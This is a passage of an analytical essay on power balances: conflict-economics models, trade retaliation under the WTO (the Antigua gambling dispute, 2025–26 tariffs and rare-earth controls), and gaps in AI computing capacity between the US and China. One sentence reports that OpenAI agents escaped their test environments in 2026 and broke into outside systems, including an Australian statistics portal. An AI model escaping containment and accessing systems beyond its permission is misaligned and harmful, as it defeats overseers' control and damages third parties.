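The income condition can fail even when decisiveness is low. Suppose ten equal parties produce 100 units of food a year and use 40 to feed fighters. Each party has 6 units left and needs 5 to survive. If a drought cuts the harvest to 80 and nobody dares to dismiss any fighters, each party has only 4. Some will then starve or submit to a stronger party in return for food.

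Hirshleifer treated each party as a single decision-maker. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, modelled groups whose members decide for themselves how hard to fight. In this model, unlike Hirshleifer's, fighting and production can continue side by side even when decisiveness is above 1 and every member has a strict minimum income.

Free-riding can hold back an aggressor's own men, just as it keeps weak parties from uniting against the aggressor. Suppose one man's extra day of raiding would bring his group of ten a gain of 50, which they share equally. He would receive 5 but bear all the risk, so he stays at home if he values his safety that day at more than 5, even though the group as a whole would gain from the raid.

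This protection has limits. In Hausken's model, the balance gradually becomes easier to upset as fights become more decisive or the cost of fighting rises. It is also easier to upset when the groups differ in fighting skill or are equal in size. More decisive fights reduce the number of groups that can survive together, while a higher cost of fighting increases it. A leader can also overcome free-riding by paying or compelling each fighter. Qin did both, which made it much more like Hirshleifer's single decision-maker than a band of volunteers.

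### Anarchy in the laboratory

Economists have tested parts of this theory in experiments where people earn money by producing or stealing. *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003) describes a 1998 experiment in which Hirshleifer and two colleagues gave the two people in each pair unequal endowments. Each person chose how much to put into producing a joint income and how much into fighting over its division. People produced less when the rules made fighting more effective. Under some rules, the partners' incomes ended up closer together than their endowments had been. This "paradox of power" arises because the poorer partner has little output of their own to give up by fighting and can win some of the richer partner's output.

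Duffy and Kim tested larger groups in three sessions, each with ten students who played 30 rounds and could not talk to each other. In every round, each student chose to be a producer or a predator, though the instructions used neutral labels. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. A ratio-form contest with a decisiveness of 1 determined how their output was split between producers and predators.

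With the payoffs Duffy and Kim chose, theory predicted that seven of the ten students would be predators. The other three would be producers, who would spend 70 percent of their time on defence and still lose more than three-quarters of their output. A predator would earn $0.60 a round and a producer $0.41. If all ten had produced and spent no time on defence, each would have earned $6, but any of them could have made far more by becoming a predator.

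In the last ten rounds, an average of slightly more than seven students were predators, close to the prediction, but producers spent only 56 percent of their time on defence. In one group, the figure was only 29 percent. In two of that group's 30 rounds, all ten students chose to be predators, so nobody produced or earned anything. Duffy and Kim call this a breakdown into amorphy.

Three other groups had an eleventh student, who set the share of their time that all producers had to spend on defence and earned the same as a producer. Theory predicted that this student would require 80 percent, that nobody would then choose to be a predator, and that everyone would earn $1.20. In the last ten rounds, the required share averaged 79 percent and the number of predators averaged less than one per round. Some of these students lowered the share to 70 percent, hoping that the others would go on producing,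 but between four and eight of them became predators at once.

A single person who can set everyone's contribution can evidently stop producers from relying on each other's defence. The experiment is much weaker evidence that people should accept a sovereign, because the student in charge could not steal and earned more only when the producers did, and all the students were equally strong. Ostrom's groups did well without a ruler when they could talk and choose their own fines, so conversation might explain some of the improvement that came with the eleventh student.

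### Whether the weaker parties will combine

Suppose three parties have forces of 45, 30 and 25. The two weaker ones have 55 between them, more than the strongest. With a decisiveness of 3, they have a 65 percent chance of winning if they fight together. If one stays neutral and the other fights alone, the party with 30 has a 23 percent chance and the party with 25 has a 15 percent chance.

They also have to consider what happens after they win. In Garfinkel (2003), *On The Stability Of Group Formation*, members of a group pool their efforts in a winner-take-all contest and, if they win, use the prize in joint production. Forming groups makes the main contest less severe than if everyone fought alone, but the winners then fight over what they have produced together. The clans that overthrew Siad Barre broke up in a similar way. In the example, the party with 25 may hesitate to help destroy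 the strongest party, because it would then have to face the party with 30 alone.

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) gives a more general theory of which arrangements survive. In its model, each arrangement determines what everyone earns and which groups can replace it with another. People look far ahead and cannot bind themselves to promises. An arrangement is then stable if no group with the power to replace it would prefer another stable arrangement.

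In one example, a king's elite must decide whether to grant a constitution. Suppose the elite earns 5 a year under absolute monarchy, 8 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy. The middle class would also gain from a constitution, but it would then have the power to introduce democracy, which it likes best. If the elite grants the constitution, it gets 8 for one year and 2 a year from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 26, compared with 50 for keeping the absolute monarchy. The elite therefore refuses a reform that would benefit both sides, because the middle class cannot make a binding promise not to introduce democracy. The same inability to make a binding promise kept Genoa's clans from buying the podestà's help.

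If members with more than half of any group's force can expel the rest and take their property, the reasoning implies that all three armed parties survive, even though any two of them could destroy the third. The parties with 45 and 30 could expel the party with 25, but the party with 45 could then expel the party with 30, so the party with 30 refuses to take part. The party with 25 refuses to join either of the others for the same reason, so no pair forms.

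If the strongest party attacks the party with 30, the party with 25 should still help the defender, since otherwise it will face a much stronger opponent next. Its best policy is to help repel the attack and then let the attacker survive as a counterweight. If the strongest party had 60 instead of 45, this policy would fail, because the strongest party could expel the other two without a partner.

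A fourth party with a force of 20 would be less safe than any of the original three. The parties with 45, 30 and 25 can expel it without fearing each other afterwards, because they know the three of them form a stable group. Poland's neighbours were in a similar position in 1772. A balance that protects its members can therefore make it safer for them to attack an outsider.

These conclusions depend on the parties knowing each other's strength and caring enough about the future to refuse an immediate gain. The king of Chu did not meet the second condition when he gave up his alliance with Qi in exchange for what Qin offered him. The parties must also expect the strongest party to turn on its partners, but a ruler who has been promised peace may convince himself that it will not.

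### Outsiders and cannon

Coalitions can prevent domination, but David Levine and Salvatore Modica emphasise a different safeguard, interference by outsiders whom the main contestants cannot easily conquer. In the basic model of their 2013 paper, *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, two societies compete for land, and at most one unit changes hands at a time. A society's risk of losing a unit depends on the ratio of its strength to its opponent's, and becomes very small once that ratio passes a threshold. The outsiders disrupt both societies equally, so their strength counts on both sides of the ratio.

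Suppose there are ten units of land, each supporting one unit of force. A society is safe only if the ratio of its force to the force on the remaining land is above 3, after the outsiders' strength is added to both sides. If the outsiders' strength is 3, a society with all the land has a ratio of 13 to 3, or 4.3, and is safe. A society with nine units has a ratio of 12 to 4, which is exactly 3, so it is not safe. Any division of the land therefore keeps changing until one society has everything, and then the changes almost stop. If the outsiders' strength is 6, even a society with all the land has a ratio of only 16 to 6, or 2.7. It soon loses some land, and domination is no more common than any other division.

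In this model, even if two societies are equally strong, one will end up holding everything, and chance decides which. If one generates more force from its land, that one will dominate most of the time. Levine and Modica find that conflict favours institutions that maximise the state's power rather than people's welfare, with high taxes and well-paid officials. The ruled would then be worse off than under more efficient institutions, although there would be less war.

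They extend the result to many societies but assume that several separate opponents are less dangerous than one opponent with the same total strength. That assumption largely rules out a balancing coalition that fights as a single force, so the model shows what happens when coalitions fail but doesn't explain why they fail.

The history they cite is consistent with a tendency to domination. By their count, one state ruled China for about 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, Egypt for 87 percent of the 1,617 years to 1069 BCE, and Persia for 84 percent of the 1,201 years to 651 CE. The main exceptions were India and, after the fall of Rome, continental Europe, which both had strong outsiders nearby. Central Asian armies repeatedly invaded India. The Vikings and later England interfered in continental Europe from across the sea, and England always supported the weaker side.

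This left unexplained why Europe produced many more inventions than India, when both had competing states. Levine and Modica (2022), in *Survival of the Weakest*, address this question by distinguishing two kinds of society. In an extractive society, a military elite takes a large part of the commercial elite's income, while in an inclusive society it takes much less. They assume that an extractive society is more likely to win a war between the two, which makes it hard to see how inclusive societies could survive.

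Levine and Modica's answer depends partly on fortifications. Behind strong walls, a small garrison can hold off a large army, and additional defenders make little difference. Their example is Masada, where about 1,000 people resisted the Romans for years, and where they think 2,000 or 3,000 would hardly have done better. When walls largely decide the outcome, merchants gain little from being willing to fight hard to avoid being plundered. Once cannon can break the walls, the result depends on how hard people defend themselves, and merchants in an inclusive society have a great deal to defend.

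Inclusive societies are also bad at holding conquered land. The conquered merchants pay heavy transfers to the foreign military elite, so they have a strong reason to revolt, while the conquerors' own merchants gain nothing from the occupation and don't fight to keep it. An inclusive empire therefore soon splits back into two inclusive societies.

The model has three typical outcomes. Weak outsiders lead to domination by one extractive society, whether or not anyone has cannon. Strong outsiders lead to a balance between extractive societies if walls are strong, and make a balance between inclusive societies possible if cannon are effective. Levine and Modica place Renaissance Europe in the last group, along with China under the Song dynasty (960–1279), which faced a rival state in the north-east. They think the Mongol conquests ended this balance in China because Genghis Khan's armies and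 their families settled across Asia, leaving few people in Mongolia to threaten later Chinese dynasties. China still had cannon but no longer faced strong outsiders, and it returned to rule by one extractive state.

The model matches 14 of the 15 periods in Chinese, Indian and European history that Levine and Modica examine. The exception is China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, when one state ruled although the model predicts a balance of power. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Levine and Modica themselves classified the walls, outsiders and institutions, and they found only two periods with inclusive institutions. In 2013 they had explained China's frequent unity by arguing that Mongolia's population was tiny compared with China's, but in 2022 they classified China's outsiders as strong for most of the thousand years before the Mongol conquest.

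Whether power concentrates also depends heavily on what outsiders want. Levine and Modica assume that outsiders disrupt a dominant power, as England did in Europe, and acknowledge that their model no longer applies after the sixteenth century, when Europeans began to build empires overseas. But outsiders had often conquered before then. The assumption fits Somalia fairly well, since its foreign sponsors were rivals, but it does not fit Iceland, which an outsider absorbed.

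### More centres, less balance

Friedman expected many protection agencies to be safer than two or three, because many would find it harder to conspire. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) gives a reason why a large number may be less stable, even if nobody conspires. In the model, several families or groups compete in every generation for a prize of fixed size. Each inherits power, such as weapons, connections or money for lobbying. Power declines without upkeep, and building it quickly takes more resources per unit than building it slowly.

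The competitors fight a difference-form contest, which Hirshleifer introduced in 1989 as an alternative to the ratio form that Gordon Tullock had used. The chance of winning depends on the gap in power between the parties instead of the ratio. With two parties, the first wins with probability

e^(λx₁) / (e^(λx₁) + e^(λx₂)),

where x₁ and x₂ are their amounts of power and λ measures how much power matters, much as decisiveness does in the ratio form. If λ is 1, a lead of one unit gives a 73 percent chance of winning, whether the parties have 2 and 1 or 11 and 10. In a ratio-form contest with a decisiveness of 1, the chances would be 67 and 52 percent. The difference form also leaves a party with no power a small chance, about 5 percent against an opponent with 3 units.

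Two opposing incentives follow from this formula. For a small increase in power, a party whose chance of winning is p gains λp(1 − p) per unit added. Between two parties, this gain is largest when both have an even chance, so close rivals push each other to add more power. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

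Parties that are far behind tend to give up. If three parties have chances of 80, 10 and 10 percent, more power is worth 0.16λ per unit to the leader but only 0.09λ to each of the others. If upkeep costs 0.12λ, the leader maintains its power and the others let theirs decay, which puts them even further behind. The leader may eventually let its power decay too, but by then it has no serious rival. When two or three parties are close to each other and far ahead of everyone else, they keep competing and the rest drop out, leaving an oligarchy.

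Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had already shown, in a model with only a state and its society, that competition between well-matched sides can keep both strong and neither dominant. Papazyan finds that this works only in small groups. Among N equal parties, each has a chance of 1/N, so more power is worth

λ(N − 1)/N²

per unit. If λ is 4, that is 1 with two parties, 0.64 with five, 0.36 with ten and only about 0.04 with a hundred. Suppose upkeep costs 0.3 per unit. Equality at full strength is then stable with up to 12 parties but not with 13. A party with one chance in a hundred barely improves its prospects by keeping up, so it stops trying. Dictatorships and small oligarchies remain stable however large the society becomes. A dictator even has to hold more power in a large society, because many powerless people with a tiny chance each add up to a real threat.

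Papazyan's conditions also allow a large group to remain equal, with no one holding power, as long as the first unit of power is not worth acquiring. Such a group can recover if one member builds up a little power, but not necessarily if that member builds up a lot.

In Papazyan's model, raising λ from 4 to 8 increases the largest stable group of equals from 12 to 25, because falling behind becomes more damaging. In Hirshleifer's model, more decisive fighting destroys the balance. The results differ because Hirshleifer's winners can use captured resources in the next fight, while Papazyan's winners consume the prize. Papazyan acknowledges that inequality becomes more likely if winning a conflict also increases the winner's power. Even when winners consume the prize, a higher λ helps preserve equality only among parties that are already close to equal. In an unequal society, it makes the leaders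 pull ahead faster.

Other assumptions can reverse the result. The model assumes that each generation cares only about its own contest. If the parties were patient enough, equality at full strength would be the only stable outcome, because the lasting benefit of power would outweigh the burden of building it. Equality can also survive in a large society if the prize grows fast enough with the number of parties. Papazyan suggests that the model explains why power is concentrating in many large countries and predicts that the trend will not correct itself. These are bold claims, because the paper does not test the model on data from those countries.

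The most important omission is coalitions, which Papazyan leaves for future work. Suppose a hundred equal parties form five alliances of twenty, and the members of each share any prize equally. With five competitors, each extra unit of power is worth 0.64 to an alliance. But the member who supplies it gives up 0.3 and receives only a twentieth of the 0.64, or 0.032, so nobody contributes voluntarily. If the alliance can make all twenty contribute equally, each gives up 0.3 per unit and gets back 0.64. Friedman's 10,000 agencies could therefore restrain a strong rival if they combined into a few alliances that made their members contribute, but each alliance would then need some way to punish members who refused.

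## Trade rules enforced by retaliation, 1995 to 2026

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members, has provided judges for trade disputes between governments since 1995, but it can't make a government obey them. A member that wins a case may raise barriers against the loser's trade, but the WTO doesn't ask the other members to help, and they take no part. The winner is in much the same position as a medieval Icelander who won a lawsuit and then had to carry out the judgment himself.

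### From complaint to retaliation

A government with a complaint must first ask the other side for talks. If they fail, it can request a panel of three or so experts to judge the case. The accused government can block the first request for a panel but not the second. Either side may appeal the ruling on points of law. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, then adopt the result unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser cannot veto it.

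The Congressional Research Service (2010) describes the later stages, which deal with losers who do not comply. The loser gets a "reasonable period" to change its policy, and a second panel can decide whether it has done so. The two sides may agree on compensation, usually lower barriers to other trade. If they don't, the winner can ask permission to suspend "concessions", which are promises it has made to the loser, such as a low tariff. If the loser disputes the size of the suspension, arbitrators decide it.

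A government that wins a WTO case may block only as much trade as it is losing, and it gets nothing for losses before the deadline to comply. Suppose a barrier costs foreign exporters $100 million a year and is worth $150 million a year to the government that imposed it. If the case takes four years, that government gains $600 million before anyone may retaliate. If retaliation then costs it $100 million a year, it still gains $50 million a year by keeping the barrier. Hadfield and Weingast's boycott must cost the cheater more than it gains by cheating, but the WTO bases the punishment on the victim's loss, which may be much smaller than the cheater's gain.

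### Antigua against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 70,000 people, tested this procedure against the United States, the world's largest economy. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, reports that online gambling was Antigua's second-largest employer after tourism, with 1,900 jobs in 2001. American prosecutors had begun charging people who ran gambling sites from abroad, and in 2000 a court sentenced one of them, Jay Cohen, to 21 months in prison. In March 2003, Antigua complained to the WTO that the United States had broken its promise to open its market for "other recreational services".

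The United States replied that it had never meant to include gambling. The panel had some sympathy but held that the text of a promise outweighs one side's intentions. The WTO's appeal judges agreed in 2005. They also accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown it applied them equally to foreign and American firms taking bets on horse races. The United States left the laws unchanged, and in 2007 a compliance panel ruled for Antigua again.

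Antigua then asked to suspend obligations worth $3.443 billion a year, nearly three times the size of its economy. The United States put the loss at $500,000. The arbitrators began with two estimates of Antigua's lost gambling revenue, $304 million and $196 million a year. They reduced these to $164 million and $128 million because Antigua had also been losing business to competitors. Then they counted only horse racing, about 11 percent of all gambling, because the United States could have complied by opening that part of the market alone. After an allowance for growth, the two estimates came to $23 million and $18 million, and the arbitrators settled on $21 million. If they had counted all gambling, the figure would have been about seven times as large.

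The $21 million came to about $300 per person in Antigua and about 7 cents per person in the United States. Antigua argued that even this much retaliation would hurt its own people more than Americans if it took the usual form of tariffs. If Antigua put a 20 percent tariff on American rice that sells for $100, Antiguans would pay $120, or perhaps $110 for rice from somewhere else. The American exporter would lose a tiny customer and could sell the rice to another buyer for close to $100.

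In *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (WTO, 2007), the arbitrators accepted similar reasoning for services, the subject of the case, but did not rule on tariffs on goods. They calculated that Antigua bought roughly $100 million of services a year from the United States, enough trade to restrict. But its main service imports were transport, travel and insurance, and restricting them could damage its tourist industry and raise prices for its citizens without noticeably affecting American policy. The United States conceded that Antigua could not sensibly discourage American tourists.

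The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations to the United States. Antigua could, for example, allow local firms to sell American films or software without paying the copyright owners. Such sales would lower prices for Antiguans rather than raise them, and the losses would fall on American industries with influence in Washington. The United States objected that this would encourage uncontrolled piracy and that nobody could measure whether Antigua was staying within the limit.

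Antigua waited until January 2013 for formal authorization to suspend American intellectual property rights. Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013) reports that Antigua insisted the WTO-sanctioned suspension was not piracy. Antigua has never used the authorization. Antigua News Room's *U.S.: Antigua and Barbuda has made resolving WTO gambling dispute difficult* reports that the government told the WTO in 2023 that American delegates had made "threatening" statements, and that the "nuclear option" of retaliating would probably cause significant economic and political damage.

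Meanwhile, in May 2007, the United States began to withdraw the gambling commitment it had broken. Wohl describes this as the first such withdrawal in response to a WTO ruling. A member that withdraws a commitment has to compensate the others affected. The United States settled with Australia, Canada, the European Union and Japan, offering them open markets in services such as warehousing and technical testing. Antigua refused to settle, and according to the United States it is the only member still blocking the change.

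The American government also says that Antigua turned down offers in 2008, 2013 and 2016 and demanded hundreds of millions of dollars in cash, which the award does not provide for. It is right about the award, which allowed Antigua to retaliate but did not order the United States to pay. New (2017), in *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*, put the damages at some $200 million, roughly $21 million for each year since the award, and the American offer at about $2 million. In January 2025 Antigua said that a settlement might take "another generation", according to Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025). The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, according to Wilkinson's *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (2026).

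Unlike a weak Icelander, Antigua could not sell its claim to someone stronger. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting WTO members transfer the right to retaliate, and African countries proposed that many members retaliate together on behalf of a poor one. Members adopted neither proposal. Several developing countries spoke up for Antigua in 2023, but the rules gave them no right to do more.

### When the United States complied

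Antigua's experience is not typical of WTO disputes. The foreword to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025) says that the "vast majority" of rulings lead to compliance. That claim covers only disputes that reached a ruling, and small states are much less likely to start a dispute. The United States and the European Union have filed the most complaints. Bangladesh was the only least developed country to file one in the WTO's first 25 years, against India in 2004. A poor country may lack trade lawyers, fear losing aid, or see no point in winning a right to retaliate that it cannot use.

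A small state can win a case and sometimes get what it wanted. Costa Rica successfully challenged American limits on its exports of cotton underwear, and the United States let them lapse in March 1997, a month after the appeal ruling. But the limits were due to expire then anyway, so the American government gave up little by complying.

The United States has given up more when its opponents were large. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel. The European Union, Japan, China and five other WTO members challenged the tariffs and won. The Europeans prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed for re-election. He lifted the tariffs in December 2003, as American manufacturers who bought steel had also wanted. By then the tariffs had protected American steel companies for 21 months,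 and nobody had to compensate foreign producers.

Allies inside the United States also helped Canada and Mexico, which objected to American labels showing where livestock had been born, raised and slaughtered. American meatpackers disliked the labels too. In December 2015 arbitrators authorized the two countries to retaliate by about $1 billion a year, and Congress repealed the labeling rule for beef and pork within two weeks.

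Brazil, a larger country, got compensation by threatening the kind of retaliation that Antigua was afraid to use. After winning a case against American cotton subsidies, it threatened in 2010 to raise tariffs and suspend intellectual property rights. The United States kept most of the subsidies but agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute. Brazil's threat was credible because American companies earned far more there than in Antigua.

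Even a large economy that wins a case cannot always get the other side to comply. In 2000 the European Union won a case about an American law that lets many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying for it. In *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (EEAS, 2026), EU diplomats thanked the United States for another status report and said they would like to resolve the matter as soon as possible. At the same meeting, the EU reported on a case against it, about genetically modified products, that had also been open for many years.

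Reputation gives the United States another reason to comply. It has often relied on WTO rulings to open foreign markets, which would be harder if it ignored every ruling against itself. Butler (2018), in *Gemeinschaft as the Lynchpin of Multilateralism*, argues more broadly that the postwar system of international institutions disproportionately benefited the United States and its allies. This system made cooperation easier and reduced the need for direct coercion.

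If Butler is right, the long survival of the trade rules is good evidence that a strong state will support rules from which it gains overall, but not that rules can bind it against its interest. The steel and cotton cases come closer to showing that they can, because the United States gave up a policy or paid to keep it. But in both cases the pressure came from economies that could do real damage, or from Americans who wanted the same outcome. No comparable case shows a small state, acting alone, forcing the United States to give up something it valued.

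### How one member stopped the appeals

The WTO's founders ended the losing party's power to veto a judgment, but any member could still block the appointment of judges because filling a seat required consensus. Appeals went to the Appellate Body, which had seven members with four-year terms, three of whom heard each case. The United States blocked new appointments from 2017, and after two more terms ended in December 2019, only one judge remained.

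The United States could block appeals by withholding its consent to the selection of judges, whereas Guðmundr in Iceland had to abolish the court. It argues that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and it has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Other governments have shared some of these complaints, but few want to go without appeals altogether. In November 2026 Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start selecting judges, and the United States refused for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

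A government that loses before a panel can in practice veto the ruling again, by filing an appeal that nobody is there to hear. The members cannot adopt the ruling while the appeal is pending, so the winner never receives permission to retaliate.

In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute for the WTO's appeals court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants promise to take appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators and to accept the result. The arbitrators decided their first case in 2022, between the European Union and Colombia over frozen fries. The arrangement binds only governments that join it, and the United States has not. The European Union also passed a law in 2021 that lets it retaliate when an opponent appeals to the WTO court, which has no judges to hear the case. Antigua could pass a similar law,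 but it would still have to find a form of retaliation that did not hurt Antigua more than its opponent.

### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country, with much higher rates for many. WTO members have promised not to exceed agreed maximum tariffs and not to discriminate among one another, and the new rates broke both promises. The targeted countries shared a grievance and together traded far more than the United States.

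Few of the countries facing new American tariffs in 2025 retaliated. China did at once, and within days tariffs had risen to 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American ones. A truce in May lowered them. Canada also retaliated but dropped many of its tariffs in September. The European Union prepared measures against about €93 billion of American exports, then set them aside and accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports to the United States. Japan and South Korea accepted the same rate and promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States.

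Each government had reason to settle early. A country that retaliated alone risked even higher tariffs, while one that settled might get a better rate than its competitors. Many also relied on American military protection. Medieval Bruges had tried to split the Hansa with separate offers of this kind, but the Hansa had an assembly that could order an embargo. The WTO could not order an embargo, and its members did not organise one outside it.

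American courts did more than foreign governments to limit the tariffs, by striking down those that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows penalties for foreign practices that it judges unfair. Under that law it imposed an additional 25 percent tariff on most Brazilian goods and another 12.5 percent over allegations about forced labour. Brazil asked for a WTO panel on 24 November 2026, and the United States objected. The United States cannot block a second request, but if it loses it can appeal to the WTO's appeals body, which has no members.

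China was better placed because it controlled a chokepoint. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other products. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), it introduced export controls on some of them in April 2025 and greatly widened them in October. Weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping made a deal. The United States lowered some of its tariffs, and China suspended the wider controls. (The United States had a chokepoint of its own in advanced chips.)

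Withholding a scarce material avoids the problem that Antigua had with tariffs. A car may need only $100 worth of magnets, but the factory cannot finish it without them. If China withholds them, it loses a $100 sale, while the American manufacturer loses the sale of a car and cannot quickly find another supplier. As the deal neared its end, AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that if the controls returned, production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets could halt. On 9 November China extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It also kept a 10 percent tariff on American goods and left another 24 percent suspended, as AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports.

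The truce is a bargain between two governments that can hurt each other, and it does not require either of them to follow WTO rules. China had complied with those rules on the same metals a decade earlier. After the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case against its export quotas in 2014, China abolished the quotas the next year. By then prices had collapsed and smugglers were evading the quotas, so China gave up little. Its leverage in 2025 was much more valuable, but it may not last. Other countries can build their own mines and refineries, and every threat to cut off supplies gives them another reason to spend the money.

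## How unequal AI-backed actors are in 2026, and what AI changes

An AI-backed actor is a state, company or group whose power depends substantially on the AI systems it controls. Most AI-backed actors are subject to a state's authority. The governments of the United States and China are not, and no court or world government made them agree to their truce over tariffs and rare earths.

### Who lives under a sovereign

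Anthropic, a leading AI company, wanted assurances that the US government would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites the dispute as an example of how defence needs can push AI companies to lower their safety standards. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a court in California had found a parallel designation under a different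 law unconstitutional because it retaliated against the company for its speech.

Anthropic has some of the most capable AI in the world, but all it could do was refuse the government's terms and sue. The government could punish the company and buy from its competitors. But unlike the farmer with the stolen cattle, Anthropic had a court whose orders officials normally obey.

Governments often make little use of their power over AI companies. Chatham House points out that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion. Regulators mostly lack the computers and staff to test a leading model themselves, so they rely on what its developer tells them. A company may therefore get away with breaking the rules, but a government that wanted to stop it could hire more inspectors or send the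 police, options that medieval merchants didn't have against a ruler.

Users have states to protect them too, but the company that harms them may be based in another country. In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia among those systems. The Australian government can fine OpenAI or exclude it from the Australian market, but it can't search the company's offices in California without American help.

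The historical comparison applies most directly to states. Chatham House finds that most international institutions cannot constrain the leading AI powers. The United States has little reason to accept a treaty because it can regulate its own companies. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Even between states, the comparison fails in some ways. A poor country with nuclear weapons can deter a rich one, whereas an Icelandic farmer had no comparable weapon against a chieftain. Chieftains and kings also drew their strength mostly from land and men, which rivals could roughly count. Nobody knows how decisive an advantage in AI would be, so a country with nine times as many chips can't assume it would win a conflict.

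### How large the gaps are

Computing capacity is easier to measure than other parts of AI power, because large numbers of chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. They used the rooftop cooling equipment to estimate how much power the servers could draw, and Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has the capacity of 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000), an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. That is about 7 percent (range roughly 3 to 12 percent) of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

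Horinger is probably one of the largest sites in China, but comparing two sites is a poor way to compare two countries. Parrack puts total American computing capacity at about nine times China's, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven times. Both ratios are smaller than the one between the two sites, which is about fourteen to one.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Anyone with enough computers can download and run an open-weight model, so the best of these show roughly what a well-equipped group can get without permission. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high as each open-weight model on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable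 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on another index from the same testing company and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka reports a lag of 93 days for that date. Dborin had warned against trusting a single index, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 4.4 months.

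These comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which may be one reason Wang gives the American labs a longer lead of six to nine months. Companies can also withhold some of a released model's abilities from the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI decided to limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first.

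A lead in computing capacity can be worth more than a lead of a few months in model quality. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the capacity of its Chinese counterpart but might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, since researchers can't split all their work into parallel tasks. Capacity also determines how many copies of a model can work at once. If China had one unit of capacity and the United States had nine, and each spent half a unit on research, China would have half a unit left to run AI workers and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. China could close the gap in quality overnight by stealing an American model, but it would still have only half a unit on which to run that model.

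### Chips as a chokepoint

The American advantage in computing capacity exists partly because China needs advanced chips that American companies design, and the US government can forbid their sale. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban by renting computers in other countries. A South China Morning Post report, summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), forecast that renting would give them access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

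A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to keep companies from using remote computing to evade the existing limits on chip exports, according to BIS (2026), the agency that issued it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a licence for advanced chips if they use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires an American licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which are not under an embargo, unless the customer is American-owned.

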